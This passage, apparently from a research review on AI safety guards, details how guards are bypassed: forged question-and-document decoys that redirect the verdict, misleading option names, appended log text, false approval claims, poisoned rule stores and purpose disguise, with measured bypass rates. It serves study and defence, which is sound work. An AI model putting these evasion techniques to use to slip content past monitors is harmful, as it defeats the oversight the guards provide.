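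Researchers could also use the same models to test whether the written reasoning causes the verdict. They could give the guard an edited policy together with the reasoning it wrote for the original one. If the verdict followed the old reasoning, that reasoning would be determining it, whereas a verdict that followed the new policy would mean the guard was applying the rules without relying on that reasoning.

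### Reasoning in training and none in use

A guard might learn from written reasoning without having to produce any later. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, tried this with a model of 4 billion weights and 811,897 training samples. In use, the guard names the user's intent, the category of harm and the verdict, with no reasoning in between. The researchers first varied how many training samples included reasoning:

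| Reasoning in the training samples | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.856 |
| All samples | 0.828 |
| Half of the samples | 0.840 |
| All borderline samples and half of the rest | 0.860 |

Training the guard on too much reasoning made it worse, probably because this taught it a format that it couldn't use later. The best training mixture scored only 0.004 higher than training without reasoning. It improved results on chatbots' replies but slightly worsened them on users' requests.

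Further training on hard samples raised the average to 0.878, above the larger Qwen3Guard-8B's 0.858. This training also used written reasoning, but the researchers did not give a label-only model the same extra training. DT-Guard therefore shows that a guard can do well without reasoning at inference, but gives less evidence about how much the reasoning in its training contributed. The paper does not report speed.

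Guards that reason in internal states, as LPG does, make a similar saving. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that replacing GuardReasoner-8B's written reasoning with internal states raised F1 on requests from 80.98% to 82.82%. In six of nine comparisons, the guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) beat its teacher, which wrote out its reasoning. Guards therefore don't seem to need to write out their reasoning, at least on these fixed benchmarks.

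### The cost of a verdict

A language model runs once for every token it generates. A guard that writes T tokens of reasoning and a one-token verdict therefore runs T + 1 times, while an encoder like LeanGuard runs once. The cost of each run grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, N. If every run costs as much as reading the whole text, then

cost ratio = (T + 1) × (N of the reasoning guard / N of the classifier)

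For 100 tokens of reasoning and models of 1.24 billion and 0.395 billion weights, this gives

(100 + 1) × (1.24 / 0.395) ≈ 101 × 3.14 ≈ 317

In practice, the ratio is lower. Models normally store their calculations for text they have already read, so each new token needs only a small amount of extra arithmetic. For a text of 500 tokens, the guard then processes about 600 tokens in total, and the ratio of arithmetic is roughly (600 / 500) × 3.14 ≈ 3.8. The delay doesn't shrink nearly as much, because the model still has to generate its tokens one after another. The figure of 317 is best read as an upper estimate, and measured delays fall below it:

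| Slower guard | Faster guard | Delay per verdict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | ResponseGuard-2B, no reasoning | 10,120 ms and 67.6 ms | 150 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Qwen3-4B, not thinking | 8,383 ms and 238 ms | 35 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | RealGuard 8B, internal states | 792 ms and 56.8 ms | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | LPG-4B, internal states | 8,383 ms and 748 ms | 11 |

In the first row, GuardReasoner-VL-3B wrote about 238 tokens per verdict, so the formula predicts a ratio of 239 × 3/2 ≈ 359, more than twice the measured ratio. LPG's saving is smaller because it is about the same size as Qwen3-4B and still computes ten internal states before it writes a verdict. LPG is only about 4.8 times faster than a version of itself that writes out its reasoning.

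These delays are comparable only within a row, because they depend heavily on the hardware, software and test texts. GuardReasoner-8B took 792 milliseconds in *RealGuard*'s tests and about 4,000 milliseconds in tests by Li and colleagues.

If a forum gets 10,000 posts a day, a single machine checking one post at a time would need more than 23 hours to check them all at 8,383 milliseconds per post, and about 40 minutes at 238 milliseconds. The longer delay could be acceptable if the forum reviewed posts after publication, but a chatbot's user would notice it on every reply.

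A fast guard can also check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence, and it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, which would be too many for most products.

In some OpenAI launches, safety reasoning took up 16% of total compute, or about 19 units for every 100 used on everything else (16/84 ≈ 0.19). It used this much even though, in some domains, smaller classifiers first select what Safety Reasoner reads. OpenAI does not say how many checks the figure covers, so the compute per verdict is unknown.

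An attacker can make a reasoning guard more expensive to run. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that hostile content can make the guard do far more computation than a verdict requires.

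## Forged policy text inside the content

Hostile content can also change which text the guard judges. Suppose a player posts the wallhack advertisement and adds a few lines underneath that imitate how the forum's software presents a post for review. These lines repeat the forum's question about cheating, then add a second post, "Where do you hide on the Harbour map?" The guard answers the question about the second post. It correctly judges that post "safe", and the forum publishes everything, including the advertisement.

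The harmless second post is a decoy, and the lines that make it look like the next item for review are forged policy text. The guard applies its rules correctly, but to the decoy instead of the advertisement. This differs from persuasion, where a player might write "the moderators have approved this sale" to get a lenient verdict while the guard still judges the advertisement. A stricter policy is little help against the decoy, because a question about hiding places is harmless under almost any policy.

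### The attack on Shieldstral

Kanwat calls this "target rebinding" and tested it most thoroughly on Shieldstral. The content goes into the last of Shieldstral's three labelled fields, the document, and can include labels of its own. If it does, the input has two questions, each followed by a document, and nothing marks which pair came from the developer. Training probably didn't teach the model which pair to use either, since the samples that *Shieldstral* describes have one question and one document each.

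Kanwat took 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection and kept the 75 that Shieldstral flagged with a score above 0.9. Kanwat set the procedure and predictions in advance, then added different kinds of text after the requests and counted how many Shieldstral let through.

| Text added after the request | Bypass rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A sentence telling the guard to disregard the text above | 0% |
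| Harmless filler of similar length | 0% |
| Forged instruction | 0% |
| Forged instruction and question | 0% |
| Forged document | 9% |
| Forged question and document | 100% |
| Forged instruction, question and document | 92% |

The forged question and document together lowered the median score from 0.986 to 0.016. Every attacked request scored 0.469 or lower, below the usual threshold of 0.5. Even at a threshold of 0.1, 84% of them bypassed the classifier.

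The last row counts against persuasion as an explanation. In that row, the attacker used a forged instruction to disregard what came before. If the guard were following the attacker's instructions, this should have made the attack stronger, but the guard caught six more requests with the instruction than without it.

Hiding the developer's question gives little protection. When the forged question was a paraphrase of the real one, the attack still got every request past the guard. With a generic question about safety it got 89% through, and with a question on an unrelated subject only 9%. The attacker therefore has to know roughly what a safety guard asks, but that is easy to guess. The wording of the policy also mattered much less than Kanwat had predicted. Over eight versions of the policy, with forged questions to match, the bypass rate ranged from 87% to 100%.

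### The last complete task

Kanwat's explanation is that a guard judges the last complete task in its input. For Shieldstral, a question followed by a document makes a complete task. That would explain why a forged document alone rarely worked and a forged question without a document never did. If the guard is judging the decoy, a harmful decoy should get the whole post flagged, which is easy to check.

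Kanwat tried this on 39 requests, changing only the decoy. All of them passed with a harmless decoy, and none passed with a harmful one. With a borderline decoy, which Shieldstral scored at 0.03 on its own, 33% passed. Distraction doesn't easily explain these results, because the forged structure was the same each time. Persuasion doesn't either, because none of the decoys argued for leniency.

A larger test used 150 requests and 40 decoys. With decoys that scored below 0.1 on their own, 98% of requests got past the classifier, and with decoys that scored above 0.9, none did. The rank correlation between a decoy's own score and its bypass rate was −0.84, where −1 would mean that a decoy scored as more harmful always had a lower bypass rate. Kanwat had predicted −0.8 or stronger, but the uncertainty range of −0.93 to −0.67 includes weaker correlations, so the result only partly confirms the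 prediction.

With the borderline decoy, Shieldstral's median score was 0.71, far above the decoy's own 0.03, so the original request must still have contributed. Shieldstral passed every request when the forged pair came after the request, but only 15% when it came before. It passed none when harmless filler came last, so its score doesn't depend only on the end of its input.

Forging the classifier's answer worked much less well than forging its task. Kanwat wrote four kinds of text that imitated a finished verdict or an approval, and each got between 6% and 19% of 200 flagged requests past the classifier. The forged pair got 96% of the same requests past it.

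The three-decoy comparison came after the pre-registered run, which weakens this evidence. Kanwat had picked a "harmful" decoy for that run, but it turned out to be the borderline one, so the registered test of harmful decoys never took place. The 40-decoy test largely makes up for this.

Kanwat also used activation patching to look for the mechanism inside the model. Activation patching means running a model on two inputs, copying its internal activity at a chosen position from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes. The two inputs were an attacked post and the same post with the request and the decoy swapped.

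Copying the activity at the final position, at layer 20 or later, changed at least 99% of verdicts. That shows only that the model forms its answer there, which would be true on any account of the attack. Copying the activity at the forged labels changed at most 3% of verdicts, but the text at those positions was the same in both runs, so this doesn't show that the labels are unimportant. Kanwat did not copy activity at the request or the decoy, where the two inputs differed, and treats the experiment as uninformative. The case for the "last complete task" account therefore rests on how the guard behaves, and Kanwat describes it as a hypothesis that fits the results but hasn't been established as their cause.

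### The same attack on five guards

Kanwat then built a benchmark called GuardRebind from six public collections of harmful text. It has 52 families of attacks, which vary in, for example, the style of the forged labels, the number of forged tasks and the harmfulness of the decoy. Kanwat ran them on Shieldstral, gpt-oss-safeguard and three fixed classifiers: a small version of Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Kanwat used 600 harmful texts to test each model, but only 200 for gpt-oss-safeguard because each call to it cost money.

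The "guard-native" attack imitates the whole task in the guard's own format. The "best" attack is whichever of the 52 families worked best on that guard.

| Guard | Harmful texts missed without an attack | Bypass rate, guard-native attack | Bypass rate, best attack | Bypass rate, strongest forgery with a harmful decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 71.7% | 99.2% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.5% | 71.7% | 100% | 9.4% |
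| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 73.6% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 81.7% | 93.4% | 0% |

Kanwat chose the best attack for each guard after seeing the results, so that column shows what an attacker with a copy of the guard could achieve by trying all 52. The guard-native column is a fairer estimate for a single planned attempt, because Kanwat fixed that attack before running the test set, after revising the Qwen3Guard version on separate training data. The choice of attack makes a large difference. On Llama Guard 3, 44 of the 52 attack families got more than half of the previously flagged texts past the guard, but only 16 did so on gpt-oss-safeguard and eight on Qwen3Guard.

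Shieldstral's 71.7% is lower than the 100% in the first experiment because the conditions were harder for the attacker. The texts came from more sources, and the decoys and forged questions varied instead of being one pair known to work.

ShieldGemma missed 72% of the harmful texts before any attack, so its 100% in the best-attack column means the attack made it miss the remaining 28% too.

The last column suggests that the guards don't all fail for the same reason. On four of them, harmful decoys mostly stopped the attack, as expected if the guard is judging the decoy. On ShieldGemma, one forgery got 84.3% of texts past the guard with a harmful decoy and 83.3% with a harmless one. The forged text clearly disrupts ShieldGemma, but the guard doesn't seem to be judging the decoy.

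Llama Guard 3's weakness is partly a sensitivity to whatever comes last. Appending harmless text with no forged structure got 41.2% of its flagged texts through, compared with 4.3% for Shieldstral. Qwen3Guard was the hardest to redirect. In a small trial, imitating only the conversation got 5 of 40 texts through, while imitating the entire task got all 40. Filler of the same length got few texts through on the main benchmark, so the length of the forgery doesn't explain the difference.

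These results fit the idea that each guard's format determines what counts as a complete task. They also mean a developer can't protect a guard by defending only the document field, since a forged question or policy can help the decoy work.

Kanwat judged the attack's success by the guard's verdict and did not check whether a chatbot behind the guard would have acted on the request. The texts were mostly short, and the experiments didn't include web pages, tool results or long conversations. Kanwat reported the attack to the makers of all five guards in October 2026, and none had replied when the paper came out.

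### A policy behind a role boundary

gpt-oss-safeguard should have been the most difficult of these guards to attack with forged text. Kanwat put the policy in the system message, which the model has learned to follow over the user message that held the content.

In a first trial on gpt-oss-safeguard with 30 flagged AdvBench requests, an attack adapted to the guard's format got all 30 past it. A plain claim that the content was safe got none through. A version of the attack with no instruction got 93% through with a harmless decoy and 0% with a harmful one, the same pattern as on Shieldstral. Simply ordering the guard to give the lenient answer got 20% through, so it was also somewhat vulnerable to simple commands.

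On the larger benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard had flagged 113 texts. The guard-native attack, which contained no instruction to be lenient, got 71.7% of them past the classifier, with an uncertainty range of 65% to 79%. The best attack got all 113 through, but it included an instruction to disregard earlier text, so its result doesn't separate the effect of the decoy from that of the command.

The role boundary gave some protection. Forged policy text in a generic style got only 2% to 13% of texts past the guard, so an attacker has to imitate the guard's own format, which OpenAI publishes.

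When the content contained several forged tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes gave several verdicts. Kanwat counted a text as flagged if any of those verdicts was "unsafe". Counting only the last verdict would have raised the bypass rate for two families of attacks from about 3% to about 90%. The forum's software could easily make that mistake if it searched the answer for the final 0 or 1. Rejecting any reply with more than one verdict would be safer.

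Kanwat used the model through a hosting company, so it is unclear whether the host's software contributed to the failure. Chat software marks the start of each message with special tokens. If the host converted the attacker's imitation markers into real tokens, the content would have crossed the role boundary, and the host's software would be partly at fault. If the markers stayed ordinary text, the model itself failed to maintain the boundary. Kanwat planned a comparison with that conversion switched off but did not include it in the benchmark run.

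OpenAI's own tests of conflicts between messages give some reason to doubt the model. In one, the hijacking test, the user tries to get the model to write "access granted", which the system message forbids unless a secret condition is met. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection hijacking | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
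| Keeping the system prompt secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Withholding a phrase, rule in system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Withholding a phrase, rule in developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Protecting a password, rule in system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Protecting a password, rule in developer message | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

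(OpenAI's heading for the last column repeats the larger model's name in the phrase and password tests, which looks like a slip.)

The safeguard models did worse than the models they came from in ten of the twelve comparisons, including all six for the smaller safeguard model. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know why. It also considers these scores less important for models that aren't meant to talk to users, but these models routinely read hostile user messages, and they rely on the same order of priority to follow their policy over any instructions in those messages.

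These tests show that a user message can often override a rule that is supposed to outrank it, which makes the 71.7% less surprising. But none of them involves classifying content, so their scores aren't bypass rates. They also give the model two conflicting instructions, whereas a forged task can work without any instruction to disobey.

They may also help a developer decide where to put the policy, since the published examples disagree. The smaller safeguard model withheld a phrase more reliably when the rule was in the system message (0.642) than in the developer message (0.439). The gap was small for the larger model, and neither location had much advantage for passwords. The system message looks like the better place if the hosting company allows it, although Kanwat's attack succeeded against a policy placed there.

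*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that language models, including the gpt-oss models, infer who is speaking more from the style of a text than from the tags around it. This suggests one reason why a role boundary might fail.

### Misleading names for the options

All of these attacks left the developer's policy unchanged. Some systems, however, assemble the policy at runtime from a configuration file, a fetched document or a description supplied by a tool. An attacker who can influence one of those sources doesn't need to forge a policy inside the content, because the guard will receive the altered text as part of the real policy.

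Decision models are well suited to studying this because the caller supplies a short name and a written definition for each option. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) examined what happens when the name is misleading but the definition is correct. They tested seven open models as guards for AI agents: five decision models and, for comparison, two sizes of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose language model.

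Their benchmark, GuardBench, consists of invented tool calls. Each call has six attributes, such as where the data is going, whether it contains a password or other credential, and whether the user approved the action. Each of the six policies is a rule about those attributes. One blocks any action that can't be undone and that the user did not approve. Because the researchers generated every call from known attributes, a program can compute the correct verdict without labelling mistakes.

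Azizi and colleagues report false approvals, which let a prohibited action run, separately from false blocks, which stop a permitted one. The false-approval rate is 1 − recall. They argue that a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error a guard tends to make. On three public collections of real messages, for example, one model had a false-approval rate of 0.7% on one task, but it also blocked every harmless message.

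For the attack on names, the researchers tried 198 words as the name of the option that allows an action. They kept that option's definition, the blocking option's name and definition, and the tool call the same. The table gives the average false-approval rate over the six policies.

| Model | Honest names | Ten names tried at random | Most harmful name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-EN | 59.7% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
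| LAYA-ML | 82.0% | 85.9% | 100% |
| LAYA-TD | 60.0% | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7% | 89.1% | 100% |
| RLCD | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| von | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The three LAYA models allowed most prohibited actions even with honest names. Qwen2.5-7B is more worrying because it caught about 95% of violations until a single ordinary word in the wrong place made it approve all of them, under all six policies.

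A name could cause false approvals without suggesting permission. On the one policy that LAYA-TD normally handled well, names that referred to security actions raised false approvals from 0% to an average of 57%, and unrelated nouns raised them to 27%. An attacker may not need access to the target guard, because the names that worked best on LAYA-EN were as effective against LAYA-TD as the names that worked best on LAYA-TD itself.

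RLCD and von were unaffected because their software never passes the name to the model. In von, the program uses the name to look up the definition and passes on only the definition. A developer can therefore close this route completely by changing the surrounding code.

The researchers did not test Jev, the commercial model that introduced this way of asking questions. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* by swapping the definitions of the two names in 1,200 two-option questions, so that "yes" carried the definition that had belonged to "no". A model that follows the definitions should pick the same definition as before and return the other name.

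The swap changed Jev's choice of definition on 32.5% of questions when the names were "yes" and "no", but on only 2.1% when they were 0 and 1, so the conflict with the ordinary meaning of "yes" and "no" must account for most of the effect. Laya, an open model from the same family as those in the table above, changed 76.9% of its choices with "yes" and "no" and 6.5% with 0 and 1. Its ranking of the answers reversed, with the area under the curve falling from 93.8% to 23.2% (50% is chance), and adjusting the threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking.

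A developer could cause this failure without any attacker. If the forum's moderators ask "Is this post about cheating?" and then define "yes" as "the post is allowed", the label's name conflicts with its definition.

Neutral names worked well as a remedy when there were two options, but much less well when there were more. When Sun and colleagues replaced the original names with letters on questions that had three to sixteen options, 52.4% of Laya's decisions changed and its accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. A forum with the four options "sells a cheat", "explains a cheat", "warns without explaining" and "none of these" would do better to keep descriptive names, make sure that no outsider can edit them, and test the guard on the forum's own posts. Neither study included PolicyLM, so its sensitivity to names is unknown.

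### Irrelevant text and negated rules

Azizi and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't change the policy or forge anything. They added routine server log lines, with details such as response times, to the part of the tool call that an attacker could write. These lines had no bearing on whether the policy allowed the action.

LAYA-TD correctly blocked all 150 prohibited actions on the policy it handled well, but six lines of log text made it approve 63% of them. Over all six policies, the same six lines had a bypass rate of 83.3% on LAYA-ML, 41.1% on von and 24.2% on LAYA-EN, so hiding the option names from the model gives no protection here. Qwen2.5-7B was far more resistant, with a bypass rate between 0% and about 10% depending on the policy.

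The effect also occurred without invented tool calls. A polite seventeen-word closing, with thanks and an apology for typing mistakes, made LAYA-TD approve 88.6% of the 88 toxic messages it had correctly blocked.

These models' correct verdicts are easy to reverse because the margins are narrow. Across the messages LAYA-TD correctly blocked in the public collections, its median probability for "block" was 0.57. In one of the tool calls, the log lines lowered the probability of "block" from 0.58 to 0.48, which reversed the verdict.

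Sending uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer catches few of these attacks, because the reversed verdicts look about as certain as they did before the attack. Over 1,410 reversed verdicts, the average distance from 0.5 was 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 after it. When the researchers sent the least certain 10% of ordinary traffic for review, false approvals under attack fell only from 60% to 54%.

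Guards that generate text have a milder form of the same problem. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added background documents like those a chatbot retrieves before answering and checked whether guards changed their verdicts on users' requests. The verdicts changed in 3% to 24% of cases, averaging 10.9%, mostly from correct to wrong. The gpt-oss models changed less often than the Llama Guard family on requests, but gpt-oss-20b was the least stable of all the guards on chatbots' replies.

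Results for Jev are more reassuring. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) put hostile instructions into 510 agent tasks. The instructions shifted Jev's probabilities but rarely made it choose the attacker's target action. The attack succeeded 1.8% of the time, or 3.5% when the attacker could see the scores and adjust the text. Forcing one specific action is probably harder than turning "block" into "allow", so these figures don't contradict those for the LAYA models. Wu and Lim link the successes to decisions that were close from the start, or to cases where the attacker controlled more of the text.

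Developers can make a guard more permissive by wording a rule as a negative. Azizi and colleagues worded the same policies in different ways. One version blocked a transfer if the destination "is an outside host" and gave an example, while another blocked it if the destination did not end in the company's own address. On two policies, the negative wording raised the false-approval rate to 100%, meaning the guard never blocked anything. The researchers therefore used the positive wording for most of their attacks, so that they were attacking a guard that could work.

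For the same reason, the forum should write "Block posts that offer a cheat or explain how to use one" rather than "Block posts about cheats that are not warnings". These results come from small decision models with 151 to 421 million weights. A larger reasoning guard may handle negatives better, but choosing the positive wording has no downside.

### Poisoned policy stores

A company with hundreds of rules may keep them in a database and retrieve only the few that seem relevant to each case. Anyone who can add a rule to the database can influence many decisions at once. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, using a simulated military system that plans missions for drones and ground robots. They planted one false rule among 60 genuine ones and filled it with words common to many kinds of mission.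 The system retrieved the false rule for 17 of 20 commands.

The experiment makes the strong assumption that the attacker can write directly to the database. It also tested a planner rather than a guard, and the researchers counted how often the false rule reached the model, not how often it changed a decision. For a guard, the result shows only how little an attacker would have to plant for the guard to read it.

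Some defences write their own rules, so an attacker may be able to corrupt the rules without access to the database that stores them. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied a defence that examines each successful attack on an AI agent and adds a rule against it. They hid an instruction in a message that made the agent add an outsider to a private channel. The defence correctly identified the attack, but it often wrote a rule so broad that it treated adding people to channels as suspicious in general.

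After that single episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, down from all 50. In a second set of runs, it completed 52%. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and the defence still blocked all 60 attempts at the original attack. More direct attempts to corrupt the defence failed, including all ten that used false records of harmful actions.

The harm here is that legitimate content gets blocked, the reverse of a false approval. On the forum, a cheat seller who provoked a similar system might get it to ban every mention of cheats, which would remove players' warnings along with the advertisements. The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b did so in most trials, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted, so the defence had no attack to learn from.

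## Arguments and false claims aimed at the guard's judgement

An attacker can also use an adversarial justification, which is a claim or argument meant to get a lenient verdict on harmful text without changing the guard's task. For example, the cheat seller might write under the advertisement that the moderators have approved it, or argue that the rule on cheats doesn't cover this one.

A policy-reading guard has to establish what the content is, decide which rules cover it, check the exceptions and give an answer. The developer's software may then check how confident the answer was. Adversarial justifications come in at least five kinds, which act on different steps:

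| Kind | Step it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion that the text is safe | The final answer | Direct tests on guards, mostly small effects |
| Claimed approval or earlier verdict | The facts that the guard accepts | Many tests on guards and similar systems, with effects from none to very large |
| Argument that an exception applies | The application of the rules | Little direct evidence |
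| Claim of certainty | The confidence that the software reads | One detailed study, on news and film reviews |
| Imitated reasoning | The chain of thought | Large effects on models that answer users, no published test on guards |

Bare assertions and commands are mostly weak attacks. On Kanwat's benchmark, the strongest instruction that did not forge a whole task got 6.2% of flagged texts past gpt-oss-safeguard and at most 7.0% past three other guards, but 20.2% past ShieldGemma.

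### Claimed approvals and false facts

A claimed approval is harder to dismiss than an assertion of safety because it might be relevant under the policy. If a policy permits large transfers that a manager has approved, the guard has to consider approvals, and an attacker can invent one.

Results vary widely between guards. Forged verdicts and approval notes mostly failed against Shieldstral. But when Azizi and colleagues added three short false approvals to prohibited tool calls, LAYA-TD let through 70% of the calls on the one policy it handled well, while Qwen2.5-7B let through none on that policy.

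In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested LLM safety monitors, which approve or refuse a request or an agent's proposed action. Hu attached a note about authorisation to 754 harmful requests from the WildGuard test set and 250 unsafe agent actions from the ATBench benchmark. The table gives average approval rates for nine open models.

| Note about authorisation | WildGuard requests | ATBench actions |
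|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 53.0% |
| Claim marked as unverified | 22.5% | 62.9% |
| Claim with no mark | 29.8% | 73.5% |
| Claim marked as verified | 36.5% | 76.4% |

An unsupported claim of a supervisor's permission almost doubled approvals of the WildGuard requests, even though such permission shouldn't make a harmful request acceptable. Marking the claim as unverified removed only about half of the increase. The result in the last row is also worrying, because an attacker who can write the note can also write "verified" in it.

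The effect was much larger on 40 workplace actions where authorisation should determine whether the action is allowed, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of them when the claim was marked as unverified and 60% when the mark was missing. The mark can disappear without an attacker removing it. When Hu had models shorten such notes for an agent's memory, between 36% and 90% of the shortened notes, depending on the model, no longer showed that the claim was unverified.

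Hu's monitors had only a general instruction to check whether the action was safe and authorised. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate LLM checker received the full written policy for a smart lock, the state of the house and the message asking it to open the door. It still allowed 18% of unauthorised requests on average, ranging from 2.5% to 47.5% depending on the model. Half of the requests included a false claim of permission, but the researchers pooled the two halves, so we can't tell from this figure how much the claims contributed. Many of the errors involved near misses, such as a sensor reading one or two seconds too old, which the checkers accepted several times as often as clearly wrong values.

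The effect of a claim is easier to see in the models that controlled the lock themselves. With no rule to follow, Mistral Small 24B opened the door for 2 of 60 requests without a claim and 53 of 60 with a claim of permission. It looked up the state of the house every time when there was no claim, but only 10 times when there was one, so it evidently relied on the claim instead of checking. A guard that receives the facts in its prompt can't skip the lookup, though it can still give the facts too little weight.

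*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports more encouraging results with a verifier that reads an airline's policy and the whole conversation before an agent changes a booking. The verifier was tested on 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the customer, each run four times. The agent and verifier handled all 24 correctly in every run when there was no attack. That number fell to 21 with a false supervisor approval, 23 with a false claim that the customer's identity had been checked, and 22 with a pre-approval note planted in tool results. These drops are small, and some may be due to chance because there were so few tasks.

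Genuine approvals can also lead to errors. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes guards that correctly released one item and later released a similar but restricted one. Some of them then attributed a manager's approval to the restricted item, when only the earlier item had been approved.

The best comparison between kinds of justification comes from routine decisions, such as those about refunds and insurance claims. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave LLM reviewers written criteria, a fact sheet labelled as verified and a customer's note labelled as unverified. Each of the 130 requests lacked exactly one required item, such as a receipt, so the correct decision was always to deny. They varied only the note. The last three columns give the change in wrong approvals, in percentage points, compared with a neutral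 note.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong approvals, neutral note | False fact | False supervisor approval | Argument without new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 14.4% | +19.8 | −6.7 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 0.3% | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Off | 5.6% | +5.7 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | On | 0.0% | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 0.5% | +8.9 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
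| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 0.0% | +4.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 5.9% | +22.1 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 9.5% | +28.2 | +32.6 | +3.1 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | On | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The most effective note on most of the models was a simple false claim about the missing item. Reasoning made three of the four smaller models less likely to accept it. But with reasoning on, Seed approved 42.1% of requests that carried a forged supervisor approval, compared with 3.6% with reasoning off. GPT-6.1-Sol never approved a request it should have denied, though this result slightly overstates its reliability because the researchers had also used it to select the cases.

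A lie also worked better when it was sent after a denial. Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning approved 3.0% of new requests that contained the false fact, but 22.4% when the customer sent the same words after a denial. One likely reason is that the model treats a later message as newer than the records. With an added line stating that the records had been rechecked and had not changed, the advantage of a separate message over the same words inside the request was no longer significant, except on Seed with reasoning. Stating in the system prompt that everything the customer writes is unverified cut approvals after a denial to 5.2% or less for three of the four smaller model families, but Seed still approved 40.7% with reasoning and 58.7% without. A forum that lets a cheat seller appeal a removed post to the same guard should test the appeals separately.

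### Arguments that an exception applies

On the video-game forum, a player who wants to publish a recipe for a cheat could call it a warning and argue that the exception for warnings covers it. The guard then has to notice the exception and check whether the post meets its conditions, but it may notice the exception without checking. Under the scoring guide in *AdaGuard*, a guard gets 3 points out of 5 if it identifies an exception but doesn't evaluate whether it applies.

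An attacker could exploit this gap with an argument that draws attention to a phrase that fits the exception and away from the details that rule it out.

Even so, the arguments that Yao and colleagues tested had little effect. They used only facts from the verified sheet and raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points. On DeepSeek without reasoning, they lowered wrong approvals. This is decent evidence that arguing is weak when the correct answer is clear. It is weaker evidence about safety policies, because a receipt is either on file or missing, while an exception for warnings, education or research depends on what a text is for, which is more open to argument.

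A test by the Japanese company Elith comes closer to that situation, and it used gpt-oss-safeguard-20b itself. *Track 2*, a post by Beluuuuuuga for the company in discussion 39 of ROOST's model community on GitHub, describes 364 attack prompts based on the most effective patterns in 9,270 attempts from a hacking competition in late 2025. Elith wrote its own content policy for the guard, and 188 of the prompts (51.6%) got past the guard.

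Elith calls the guard's main weakness "purpose disguise", where the prompt presents a harmful request as education, research, translation or role-play. The guard did worst on fraud and malware, missing 65% of fraud prompts and 80% of malware prompts. It caught 9 of 12 prompts about violence.

Elith doesn't report how often the guard flagged the same requests without a disguise, so 51.6% isn't a bypass rate. Some of the prompts also used encoding or imitated system logs, which are different attacks, and the team analysed only about a quarter of the prompts in depth. A disguise also differs from an argument because it changes what the request appears to be. An attacker who asks for malware as a classroom exercise doesn't have to mention the policy or claim an exception under it.

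No published study appears to test separately whether a reasoned argument for an exception can sway a policy-reading guard. Even in *SafePyramid*, which has a rule about users who cite a supervisor's approval, the claim is aimed at a chatbot, and the guard judges how the chatbot handled it.

### Claims of certainty

If a guard returns a probability, an attacker can try to manipulate that too. A developer may send low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, hoping that an attacked model will be unsure of its answer. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested this safeguard on three LLMs and two decision models. The models sorted news articles into four topics and film reviews into positive and negative, tasks unrelated to safety.

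The researchers planted one of two notes in each text. The plain note stated that editors had already verified the label the attacker wanted. The certain note added a sentence calling that label certain and asking for full probability. An alarm went off if

1 − p > τ

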